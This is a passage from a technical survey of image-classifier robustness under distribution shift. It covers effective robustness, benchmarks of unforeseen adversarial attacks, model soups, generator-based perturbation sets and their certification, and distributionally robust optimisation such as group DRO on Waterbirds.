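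Extra training data was the main exception. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a network trained on 300 million additional images. The line predicted a drop of 8.6 points for it, and the actual drop was 7.5. This 1.1-point gain is small for so much data, and it is uncertain because another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Training on smaller random parts of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

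The result also depends on the kind of natural shift. Synthetic training may barely help on a new set of ordinary photographs but help a great deal on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A combination of two synthetic training methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7.

### When accuracies lie on a line

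The prediction $\beta$ is useful because the ordinary models lie close to a line. For ImageNetV2, the fit has an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, so standard accuracy explains almost all the differences in the models' ImageNetV2 accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found the same pattern for new versions of CIFAR-10 ($R^2$ above 0.99), synthetic fog (0.990) and satellite images from later years (0.984). Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

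Even some synthetic corruptions were exceptions, most notably Gaussian noise. The most striking exception was a set of breast tissue images from the WILDS collection, where the test images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. A hospital that chose the model with the best score on the training hospitals would therefore know almost nothing about where in that range its own results would fall.

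Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the line can even slope downwards when noisy training data is combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that have no bearing on the task. A model may have to rely on these features to fit wrongly labelled examples. This does little damage as long as the features behave as they did in training, but it can cause many errors once a shift changes them. The researchers prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after the shift.

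Some models depart from the line in the other direction. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained on the wildlife photographs alone. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, departed from the lines that earlier ImageNet models had followed, and further work traced this to its training data. This agrees with the exception Taori and colleagues had found. A line describes models trained on similar data, and a model trained on different data may not fall on it.

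Drawing a line also requires labelled images from the new condition. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examines a possible way to avoid the labelling. It compares the accuracy line with a line based on how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where the two lines match, unlabelled photographs from a new place could be enough to estimate accuracy there, but the method still needs those photographs.

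### Attacks that the defender did not train on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that lists six kinds of attack and searches within each for changes that mislead the classifier. The attacks are adversarial fog, snow, JPEG compression and Gabor noise (a striped texture), elastic warping, and an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the direction and brightness of the flakes. Light snow chosen this way lowered accuracy more than heavy random snow, so an average over random snowfalls, as in ImageNet-C, can miss serious weaknesses.

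Developers may train against other attacks but are asked to keep these six for the test. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score of a model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that a reference network reached after training against that attack. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as the network trained against the attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks.

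Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives some of the results. The $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR for $\ell_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
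| $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 32$ | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon = 2400$ | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, $\varepsilon = 16$ and $4800$ | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against one attack helps against others, but only up to a point. As $\varepsilon$ increases from 4 to 16, the $\ell_\infty$ score rises by 17 points, but the score for unforeseen attacks falls by almost 5. A developer who measured only the familiar attack would mistake this for progress. Adding a second attack to training doubled the computation and raised the best mUAR by 0.2 points. Defences designed for a particular attack scored above 80 against it, far higher than the best general defence.

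Training can raise mUAR without using attacks. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* presents a later version of the benchmark with eighteen new attacks and reports a range of defences that help.

### A bound on the loss from unforeseen attacks

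These experiments do not establish when protection should carry over. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a condition under which it does. The defender trains against a source threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a larger target threat model $T$. For every image $x$, $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ are sets of versions of $x$, including $x$ itself, and $T(x)$ contains all of $S(x)$ and some further versions. The defender can estimate the worst-case risk $L_S$ under $S$ but wants to know the worst-case risk $L_T$ under $T$.

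Split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final part $g$, which turns those numbers into scores. The variation of $h$ over a threat model $N$ is the largest distance between the features of two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

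Suppose that $g$ magnifies distances between features by at most a factor $\sigma$, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times any change in the scores (this $\rho$ is not effective robustness). Let $x_T$ be the most harmful version of $x$ in $T(x)$. The worst loss over $S(x)$ is at least the loss at $x$ itself, so the extra loss from the larger threat model is at most the difference between the losses at $x_T$ and $x$. That difference is at most $\rho\sigma\|h(x_T) - h(x)\|_2$. Both points lie in $T(x)$, so averaging over images gives

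$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

The defender doesn't know $T$ and can't compute the right-hand side. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$, which grows with its argument, is zero at zero and satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor under consideration. Then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

and the defender can tighten the bound by lowering the variation over the known set $S$.

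The two linear classifiers from the first section, with scores $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$ and $2x_1 - 0.6$, illustrate this. Let $S$ allow changes of 0.1 per pixel and $T$ changes of 0.15, and treat the score as the only feature. The variation over $S$ is $2 \times 0.1 \times 6 = 1.2$ for the first classifier and 0.4 for the second. Over $T$ both are 1.5 times as large, so we can use $s(v) = 1.5v$. With the logistic loss, $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, and the bounds on the extra loss are 1.8 and 0.6. The actual increases are about 0.15 and 0.04. The bounds are in the right order, but each is more than ten times too high. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose.

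The approach depends on whether an expansion function exists. If $S$ contains only the unaltered image, every extractor has zero variation over $S$, however much it varies over $T$, so no such function exists unless one restricts the extractors severely. Dai and colleagues prove that it exists for a class of linear extractors and for attacks bounded in norms such as $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. For neural networks, they have only measurements. In all four pairs of threat models they tried, a straight line could bound the target variation across 315 saved networks for each source attack, with slopes between 1.00 and 16.12. The theorem also assumes that the distribution $D$ of original images stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a camera that starts taking more of its pictures at night.

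Variation regularisation turns the bound into a training method. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The table shows a small network on CIFAR-10 after training against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. Each target threat model includes the training attack.

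| Test | Without the new term | With the new term |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Training attack | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Small spatial distortions | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All tested attacks together | 2.5% | 12.6% |

Robustness to spatial distortions rose fourfold, although the network had not been trained on any. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points, and it still failed on seven out of eight images when the attacker could choose among all the tested attacks.

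### Mixing robust models after training

A developer who can't foresee the attack might instead prepare several models and adjust the mixture later. Croce and colleagues start with a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and briefly retrain copies of it against other attacks or on unaltered images. They then average the parameters of the copies:

$$\theta^w = \sum_i w_i\,\theta^i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

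The result, called a model soup, is a single network that takes no longer to run than one of its ingredients. An ingredient's weight may be negative, which moves the soup away from that ingredient. On CIFAR-10, the best soup of this kind withstood all three pixel attacks on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three together.

For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues tested 460 mixtures of four models on labelled images from eight test sets. They used 1,000 images from each set except Conflict Stimuli, where they used all 1,280. Each image in that set combines the shape of one class with the texture of another.

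| Model | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Conflict Stimuli | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.4% | 64.5% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial training | 64.8% | 55.4% | 55.8% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| One soup for all sets | 72.0% | 66.8% | 53.8% | 38.5% | 59.5% |
| A separate soup for each set | 72.0% | 69.3% | 56.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Most of the gain comes from fitting the mixture to the test set. The best soup for Conflict Stimuli gives the ordinary model a negative weight, while the best soups for ImageNetV2 consist mostly of the ordinary model. Even within ImageNet-C, severe pixelation and severe JPEG compression need different ingredients. About 100 labelled images were enough to choose a good mixture. The ingredients need no training on the new condition, but somebody must first notice it and label examples.

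### From the list to an unlisted condition

A list supports a firm inference in one case. If a new environment only mixes listed conditions, and each condition $c$ occurs with probability $p_c$ regardless of what the photograph shows, the error there is

$$\sum_c p_c\,E_c \le \max_c E_c$$

where $E_c$ is the error under condition $c$. A harbour operator could insert local weather records into this formula, provided that synthetic fog is as hard for the classifier as real fog. This calculation needs the separate errors for each condition. An average over equally weighted conditions says much less, since a classifier with an average error of 1% over 75 conditions may still get 75% of images wrong in one of them.

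No such formula applies to a condition outside the list, and the evidence there is statistical. A correlation of 0.24 means the average corruption score accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Ordinary accuracy is a much better guide to performance on a close copy of the original test set, but it was nearly useless at the new hospital. An ImageNet-C score does not show which of these two cases a new environment resembles.

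A small sample from the new environment is more informative. With 100 labelled photographs and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 95% from 50%. The same photographs could be used to choose a soup, but not also to measure its accuracy, because a soup chosen for its score on those photographs will tend to score better on them than on the next hundred.

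## Learning the allowed changes in snow, fog and lighting from data

When a photograph is rotated, a simple formula gives the new position of every pixel from the angle alone, but no such formula exists for snowfall. Flakes hide some parts of a street sign and not others, the light turns grey and the road changes colour, so two pictures of the same sign can differ in almost every pixel. As with the rose hip, a pixel ball containing both would be too large. The list in ImageNet-C avoids this problem only because a programmer wrote each effect by hand. Several research groups have instead trained a neural network on example images to produce the effect, and used its outputs as the perturbation set.

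### A generator in place of the pixel ball

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call such a network a model of natural variation. The generator $G(x, d)$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $d$, and returns the same scene under the condition that $d$ encodes. One value of $d$ may give a dusting of snow and another a blizzard. The classifier should be right for every $d$ in a range $\Delta$:

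$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d\in\Delta} L(\theta, G(x,d), y)\Big]$$

When $G(x,d) = x + d$ and $\Delta$ is a small ball, this is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. A learned generator changes the shape of the set of allowed images. In these experiments, $d$ has only eight numbers, while each ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, and the generated images can lie far from the original.

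The maximum is taken separately for each image, so a low worst-case risk also limits the average loss under any mix of the conditions in $\Delta$, even if snow falls mostly on certain signs. It does not limit the loss when the signs themselves change, because the risk is still computed on original images from $D$.

To train $G$, Robey and colleagues need two collections of unlabelled images, one in clear weather and one in snow, which don't have to show the same scenes. MUNIT, an existing image-translation method, splits each clear image into its content and a few numbers for the condition, then rebuilds it with a randomly drawn condition. A second network is trained to distinguish the results from real snowy images, and the generator is trained to make that harder. Ideally, the generator's outputs have the same distribution as the snowy collection. Matching the distribution would not be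 enough to preserve the labels. If stop signs and speed limit signs were equally common, a generator that swapped them while adding snow would match the distribution just as well. MUNIT's separation of content from condition makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The inner maximum is too hard to solve exactly, so Robey and colleagues tried three training algorithms, each with a setting $k$:

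- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ random sets of conditions for a batch of images and trains on the set with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes $k$ gradient steps on $d$, much as projected gradient descent does on pixels.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) trains on all $k$ random versions of each image and doesn't look for the worst one.

All three also train on the original images.

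### From light snow to a blizzard

One experiment used CURE-TSR, a collection of street-sign images with conditions graded from level 0 (none) to level 5 (severe). The generator learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier used labels only for level 0. Two comparison classifiers also used the labels for level 2. The table shows accuracy at level 5, which none of the models were trained on.

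| Condition | Ordinary training | Training against pixel attacks | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT's advantage is smaller at level 3, where it scored 83.9% in haze and the classifier trained against pixel attacks scored 83.8%. The same photograph appears at several levels of snow, so the snow was evidently added artificially.

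In a second experiment, the generator learned each ImageNet-C corruption from ten classes, and the classifier was trained and tested on fifty others. MDA raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% under changed brightness, from 16.3% to 36.0% under frost and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. The comparison with AugMix is less informative because AugMix scored about 1% on three of the five corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among fifty classes, which suggests a fault in that baseline. In fog, where AugMix worked, it beat MDA with 29.1%.

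Generators can also be chained. Chaining one for contrast with one for fog raised accuracy on images with both changes from 8.4% to 23.2%, although the classifier had seen no image with both.

How much a generator helps depends on the images it was trained on. On snowy street signs, an ordinary classifier scored 52.0%. MDA scored 74.5% with a snow generator trained on the street signs themselves, and 62.2% with one trained on ImageNet pictures, which is less than half the gain.

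These figures are averages over fixed test images, whereas the objective concerns the worst condition for each image, so the two can diverge. On photographs of house numbers with changed brightness, MAT's accuracy fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to 75.7% with ten. Robey and colleagues found that random sampling usually gave better test accuracy than the gradient search, the reverse of the usual finding for pixel attacks.

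### Two tests for a learned set

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, ask for more expensive data and get a clearer measure of fit in return. They need pairs $(x, \tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ shows the same scene as $x$ under a changed condition. Their learned set is

$$S(x) = \{\,g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where $g$ is the generator and the code $z$ plays the part of $d$. They require two properties of a good set. The first, the necessary subset property, is that the set contains a close approximation of the real altered image: some $x' \in S(x)$ lies within a small distance of $\tilde x$. The second, sufficient likelihood, is that the generator gives $\tilde x$ a high probability when it draws $z$ at random. An attack needs the first property, since a set that misses real changes tests the wrong thing. Random sampling for training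 needs the second.

A two-pixel image shows how to measure the first. Let $x = (0.4, 0.2)$, and let the generator only brighten or darken the whole image, so that $g(z,x) = (1+z)\,x$ with $|z| \le 0.5$. Suppose the camera records $\tilde x = (0.5, 0.3)$ in brighter light. The closest generated image is $(0.52, 0.26)$, at $z = 0.3$, with a mean squared error of 0.001. If a shadow also falls across the second pixel, the camera records $(0.5, 0.1)$. The closest generated image is then $(0.44, 0.22)$, and the error is 0.009, nine times as large. The pairs would reveal this gap only if some of them contained shadows.

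Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network compresses each pair into a distribution over codes, a second predicts such a distribution from $x$ alone, and the generator rebuilds $\tilde x$ from $x$ and a code. They prove that the learned set has both properties if the rebuilt images are accurate and the two distributions are close. The error bounds depend on how well training went, and they add that autoencoders in practice may never reach the theoretical limits of these bounds.

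On held-out test images, the average error of the closest generated image was 0.005 for twelve CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for real lighting changes. If 0.005 is a mean squared error on colour values between 0 and 1, the typical deviation is about 18 of the 255 steps, more than twice the change allowed in the standard pixel attack. A correct answer on the closest generated image therefore does not guarantee a correct answer on the real one, although the deviation may well be harmless because nobody chose it to fool a classifier.

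The next table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from attacks that search the learned set for the worst code.

| Training | Unaltered | Twelve corruptions | Three corruptions not used in training | Attack, $\varepsilon = 3.9$ | Attack, $\varepsilon = 10.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
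| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On worst cases from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

(Wong and Kolter's text compares 66% with 17.8% at the smaller radius, but their table has 37.2% there.) Training on random draws gives the whole gain on ordinary corrupted images, and worst-case training helps mainly against the strongest attack. Even the larger radius reaches only the 75th percentile of the codes of corrupted images, so a quarter of those codes lie outside it.

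For lighting, Wong and Kolter used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained models to label the material in each part of the picture. Training directly on these photographs gave 45.2% accuracy on real test photographs, compared with 41.7% for worst-case training on the learned set. Under the strongest attack through the generator, the accuracies were 27.1% and 35.4% respectively. Worst-case training therefore improved robustness to the learned set's own worst cases but lowered accuracy on real photographs, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often such worst-case lighting occurs.

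### Proofs that pass through the generator

An attack that fails leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, try to prove that no code in a given range leads to a wrong answer. They train generators by Wong and Kolter's method and feed the output straight into the classifier $f$, which makes one larger network:

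$$Q_z(x) = f\big(G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x))\big)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and spread of the codes that the autoencoder predicts for $x$. For a fixed photograph with label $y$, the specification requires $Q_z(x)$ to favour $y$ for every $z$ with $\|z\| \le r$. This has the same form as the pixel-ball requirement, except that the ball contains codes, each made up of eight numbers in these experiments.

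The difficulty is in the generator's last layer. Most verification programs handle piecewise-linear networks. A ReLU unit, for example, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a verifier can split it into two linear cases. Image generators usually end in sigmoids, $\rho(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which keep colour values between 0 and 1 but have no linear pieces. Each colour value needs its own sigmoid, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072.

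A verifier can enclose each curve between straight lines and check the specification over the whole region between them. If the specification holds there, it holds for the real network, but a violation may use a point that is not on the curve. For example, if a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 2, the straight line between its endpoints passes through 0.690 at $t = 1$, where the true value is 0.731. A supposed counterexample might set the output at $t = 1$ to 0.70, which the real network can't produce.

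Wu and colleagues then refine the enclosure only where it failed. They replace the line with two segments that meet on the curve at $t = 1$, one from 0.5 to 0.731 and the other from 0.731 to 0.881. The point at 0.70 now lies outside the enclosure, and the verifier runs again. The first round adds at most 30 such bounds, and the limit doubles each round after that. Using finer bounds on all sigmoids from the start worked less well in their tests on handwritten digits.

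Refinement modestly increased the radius the method could certify. For fog on CIFAR-10 with one pair of networks, the average largest certified radius rose from 0.273 to 0.287, while the average time per proof rose from 34 to 141 seconds. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method could certify within 20 minutes each.

| Images and change | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
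|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

An image without a certificate may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time.

The networks are tiny and the radii are small. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table has two convolutional layers with three filters each and a hidden layer of 25 units, far smaller than a ResNet. Under the autoencoder's prior, each of the eight numbers in $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so even if $r$ limits each number separately, fewer than one random code in 2,000 has all eight within 0.5. Some of the numbers may hardly affect the picture, so the share of visibly different fogs may be much larger, but a certificate at $r = 0.5$ is still far from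 covering all the fog the generator can produce.

Verification can reveal differences between networks that sampling misses. On sheared digits from the generator, a network trained against pixel attacks had 79.5% accuracy, and one trained by invariant risk minimization, a method for learning from several environments, had 78.7%. At $r = 0.1$, the verifier certified 73.8% of images for the first network but only 37.0% for the second. A network trained with MDA on the right kind of change had 96.5% accuracy, and the verifier certified 86.6% of images for it.

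### Separating harmless changes from a change of label

Neither of Wong and Kolter's properties directly measures whether a generated image still matches its original label. If a snow generator's range is too wide, for example, the snow may hide the sign. Muthukumar and colleagues address this problem by considering how far a change moves an image towards examples of other classes.

For an image $x$, they choose 50 representative training images from each other class. Each representative $\tilde x$ defines an unsafe direction $u = (\tilde x - x)/\|\tilde x - x\|$. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

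$$\mathrm{PD}(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x - x\|}$$

The product $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far $\delta$ moves the image in direction $u$. With the usual $\beta = \tfrac12$, a change that moves the image halfway to a representative has a threat of 1.

Suppose an image consists of just two pixel values and lies at $(0,0)$, with representatives of other classes at $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The change $(1,0)$ has a threat of 0.5, while the equally large change $(0,1)$ has a threat of 1. The much larger change $(-3,-3)$ has a threat of 0 because it leads away from both representatives. Threat also depends on the starting point. From $(3,0)$, the change $(1,0)$ reaches the first representative and has a threat of 2, although its size in pixel distance is the same as before.

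Muthukumar and colleagues prove that an ideal version, which uses the true class boundaries, never conflicts with correct labelling at a threshold of 1. The practical version has no such guarantee, because its information about other classes comes only from the training images. In the two-value example, if there were a third class at $(-3,-3)$ with no training images, the supposedly harmless change would change the label.

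The altered versions of the rose hip from the first section all lie at the same maximum pixel distance from the original, but the threat is 0.38 for the colour change, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for the picture of another class. The order is right, but a threshold of 1 would exclude the harmless blur. In a test with 150 combinations of corruption and severity on 5,000 images, most corruptions scored well below real changes of class. Severe weather often scored high, which Muthukumar and colleagues attribute to the loss of most of the signal. A threshold on the threat function would therefore most readily exclude heavy snow and fog, the conditions the generators were built for.

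A variant of the threat measure counts only changes to the main object's pixels. On one image, it lowers the threat of a background-only change from 1.4 to 0. For the cow on sand, this variant adds the missing specification that changes to the background don't count.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested existing robust models on ImageNet, allowing only changes that were within 16/255 per colour value and had a low threat. The best model's robust accuracy against adapted standard attacks rose from 25% with the pixel limit alone to 32% with both limits, and another model's rose from 4% to 17%. The gains show that the new threat function removes some unfair attacks. The test doesn't measure whether the models cope with weather, because the pixel limit excludes large harmless changes such as fog.

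### What lies outside the generator's range

A certificate through a generator covers only the images the generator can produce. A classifier that answers "positive" when $3x_2 - x_1$ is above zero correctly labels the earlier two-pixel image $(0.4, 0.2)$. Its score is $0.2\,(1+z)$, which stays positive across every brightness the generator can produce, so a verifier would issue a certificate. But when the shadow falls and the camera records $(0.5, 0.1)$, the score is −0.2 and the answer is wrong.

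The gap exists even for conditions that the generator imitates well. Eight numbers trace out a thin surface among all possible images with 3,072 values, and a real foggy photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. A useful certificate would have to include a margin $m$ around every generated image. Let $c_m$ be the share of images for which the classifier is provably right throughout the set and its margin, and $\eta_m$ the share of real altered images that lie farther than $m$ from the set. As long as the altered images keep their labels,

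$$\text{accuracy under the real condition} \;\ge\; c_m - \eta_m$$

If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from the place of use all fell within the margin, $\eta_m$ would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The certificates of Wu and colleagues have no margin, so they don't provide such a bound for photographs. Their training images also came from a program adapted from the ImageNet-C code, although the paper's title includes the term "real-world".

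Measuring $\eta_m$ requires paired images, and Wu and colleagues note that photographing the same street under different conditions may be costly. Without pairs, one can compare whole collections of images or look at the generator's outputs. Robey and colleagues saved a generator at several stages of its training and found that classifiers became more accurate as its images became more realistic. They concede that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

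Some of a generator's omissions are predictable. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a program that adds fog to a photograph without depth information can't reproduce this. Snow may also cover a sign's lettering or make a driver's headlights glare, and a generator trained on light snow in one city may show neither. Wu and colleagues want people to inspect the generated images and the counterexamples. Anyone can see whether a counterexample shows a frog in fog that the classifier got wrong or a smear that the generator should not have made. A successful proof produces no such image, so a generator that draws only thin fog could go unnoticed unless someone compares its range with real weather.

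A developer who isn't sure which set is right could plan for several. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner study a learner that knows only a class of possible perturbation sets, and improve on earlier results for a learner that knows nothing about the set. The developer still has to choose the class.

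## Guarding against every data distribution near the training data

A search for the worst version of each photograph misses changes in the mix of photographs, such as a larger share taken at night. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the worst distribution instead. The developer chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, which contains the probability distributions that the system might meet in use, and solves

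$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution, a single misclassified image makes the worst-case error 100%. A useful set lies between these extremes.

### Every subpopulation above a certain size

One simple set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $a$ of the data. Suppose a classifier has an average error of 5% and $a$ is 20%. The worst subpopulation contains all the errors, which are 5% of the data, and another 15% that the classifier gets right. Its error is therefore 5/20, or 25%. For an average error $R$, the worst-case error is

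$$\min\left(\frac{R}{a},\, 1\right)$$

The bound covers groups that nobody has thought of, such as left-handed patients over 70, as long as they are large enough. It needs no information beyond the average error.

For the same reason, the worst-case error is useless for choosing between classifiers. The classifier in the first section was right on 98% of daytime images and 70% of night images, so its average error is 3.4% when 5% of images are taken at night. Suppose a second classifier has an error of 4% on both kinds. With $a = 5\%$, the worst-case errors are 68% and 80%, so the first classifier seems better. But at a site where half the images are taken at night, the first classifier's error is 16% and the second's is still 4%. The 68% is the error on an artificial group that includes all the first classifier's day and night mistakes, and no real site would have that mix.

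### Why the worst case can lead back to ordinary training

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the problem extends to a large family of ambiguity sets. They describe a new distribution $q$ by the ratio $r = q/p$, the factor by which it multiplies the training probability $p$ of each example. An $f$-divergence measures how far these factors are from 1:

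$$D_f[q\,\|\,p] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[f(r(x,y))\big]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Setting $f(r) = r\log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and setting $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. The ambiguity set contains every $q$ whose divergence is at most the radius $\delta$.

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so all mistakes count equally. The worst distribution can therefore multiply their probabilities by one common factor, and the worst-case error depends only on how many mistakes there are. Hu and colleagues conclude that whenever the worst-case error is below 100%, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error. For the Pearson divergence with $\delta = 0.5$, the two classifiers above have worst-case errors of 16.2% and 17.9%, which is again the wrong order for the night site.

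Developers train on a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, for which the worst case does differ from the average, but the benefit is limited. Hu and colleagues show that, for models that return a single score, any solution of DRO training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss puts more weight on examples the model gets badly wrong. Some of those examples are mislabelled, so the model becomes more sensitive to outliers.

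Their remedy is to limit the adversary's freedom. The developer sorts the training data into groups, for example by class or by the time and place of collection, and assumes that only the frequencies of the groups will change. If $R_z$ is the error in group $z$ and $p(z)$ its share of the data, the worst-case error under the Pearson divergence is, for a moderate $\delta$,

$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z - R)^2}$$

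The second term measures how unevenly the errors are distributed across the groups. With day and night as the groups and $\delta = 0.5$, the first classifier has a worst-case error of 7.7% and the second 4.0%, which correctly ranks the second as better.

Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using classes as groups. On a dataset of letters, the worst-case error under changed class frequencies was 36.6% with ordinary training, 34.7% with unrestricted DRO and 22.5% with groups. Using groups also raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The exchange isn't always worthwhile, since on satellite images the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and the worst-case error did not improve.

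### Waterbirds and the worst group

Neural networks add a difficulty that linear models do not have. To study it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They placed birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. But these images contain the information missing from the example of cows and camels, where animal and landscape always matched.

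Bird and background together define four groups, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture of them. The error of a mixture is an average of the groups' errors, so it is highest when the mixture consists of the worst group alone. The objective, known as group DRO, is therefore

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss and multiplies each update of the network by the weight of the example's group. This takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. It requires a group label for every training image, but the finished network works without them.

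| Waterbirds, test accuracy | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

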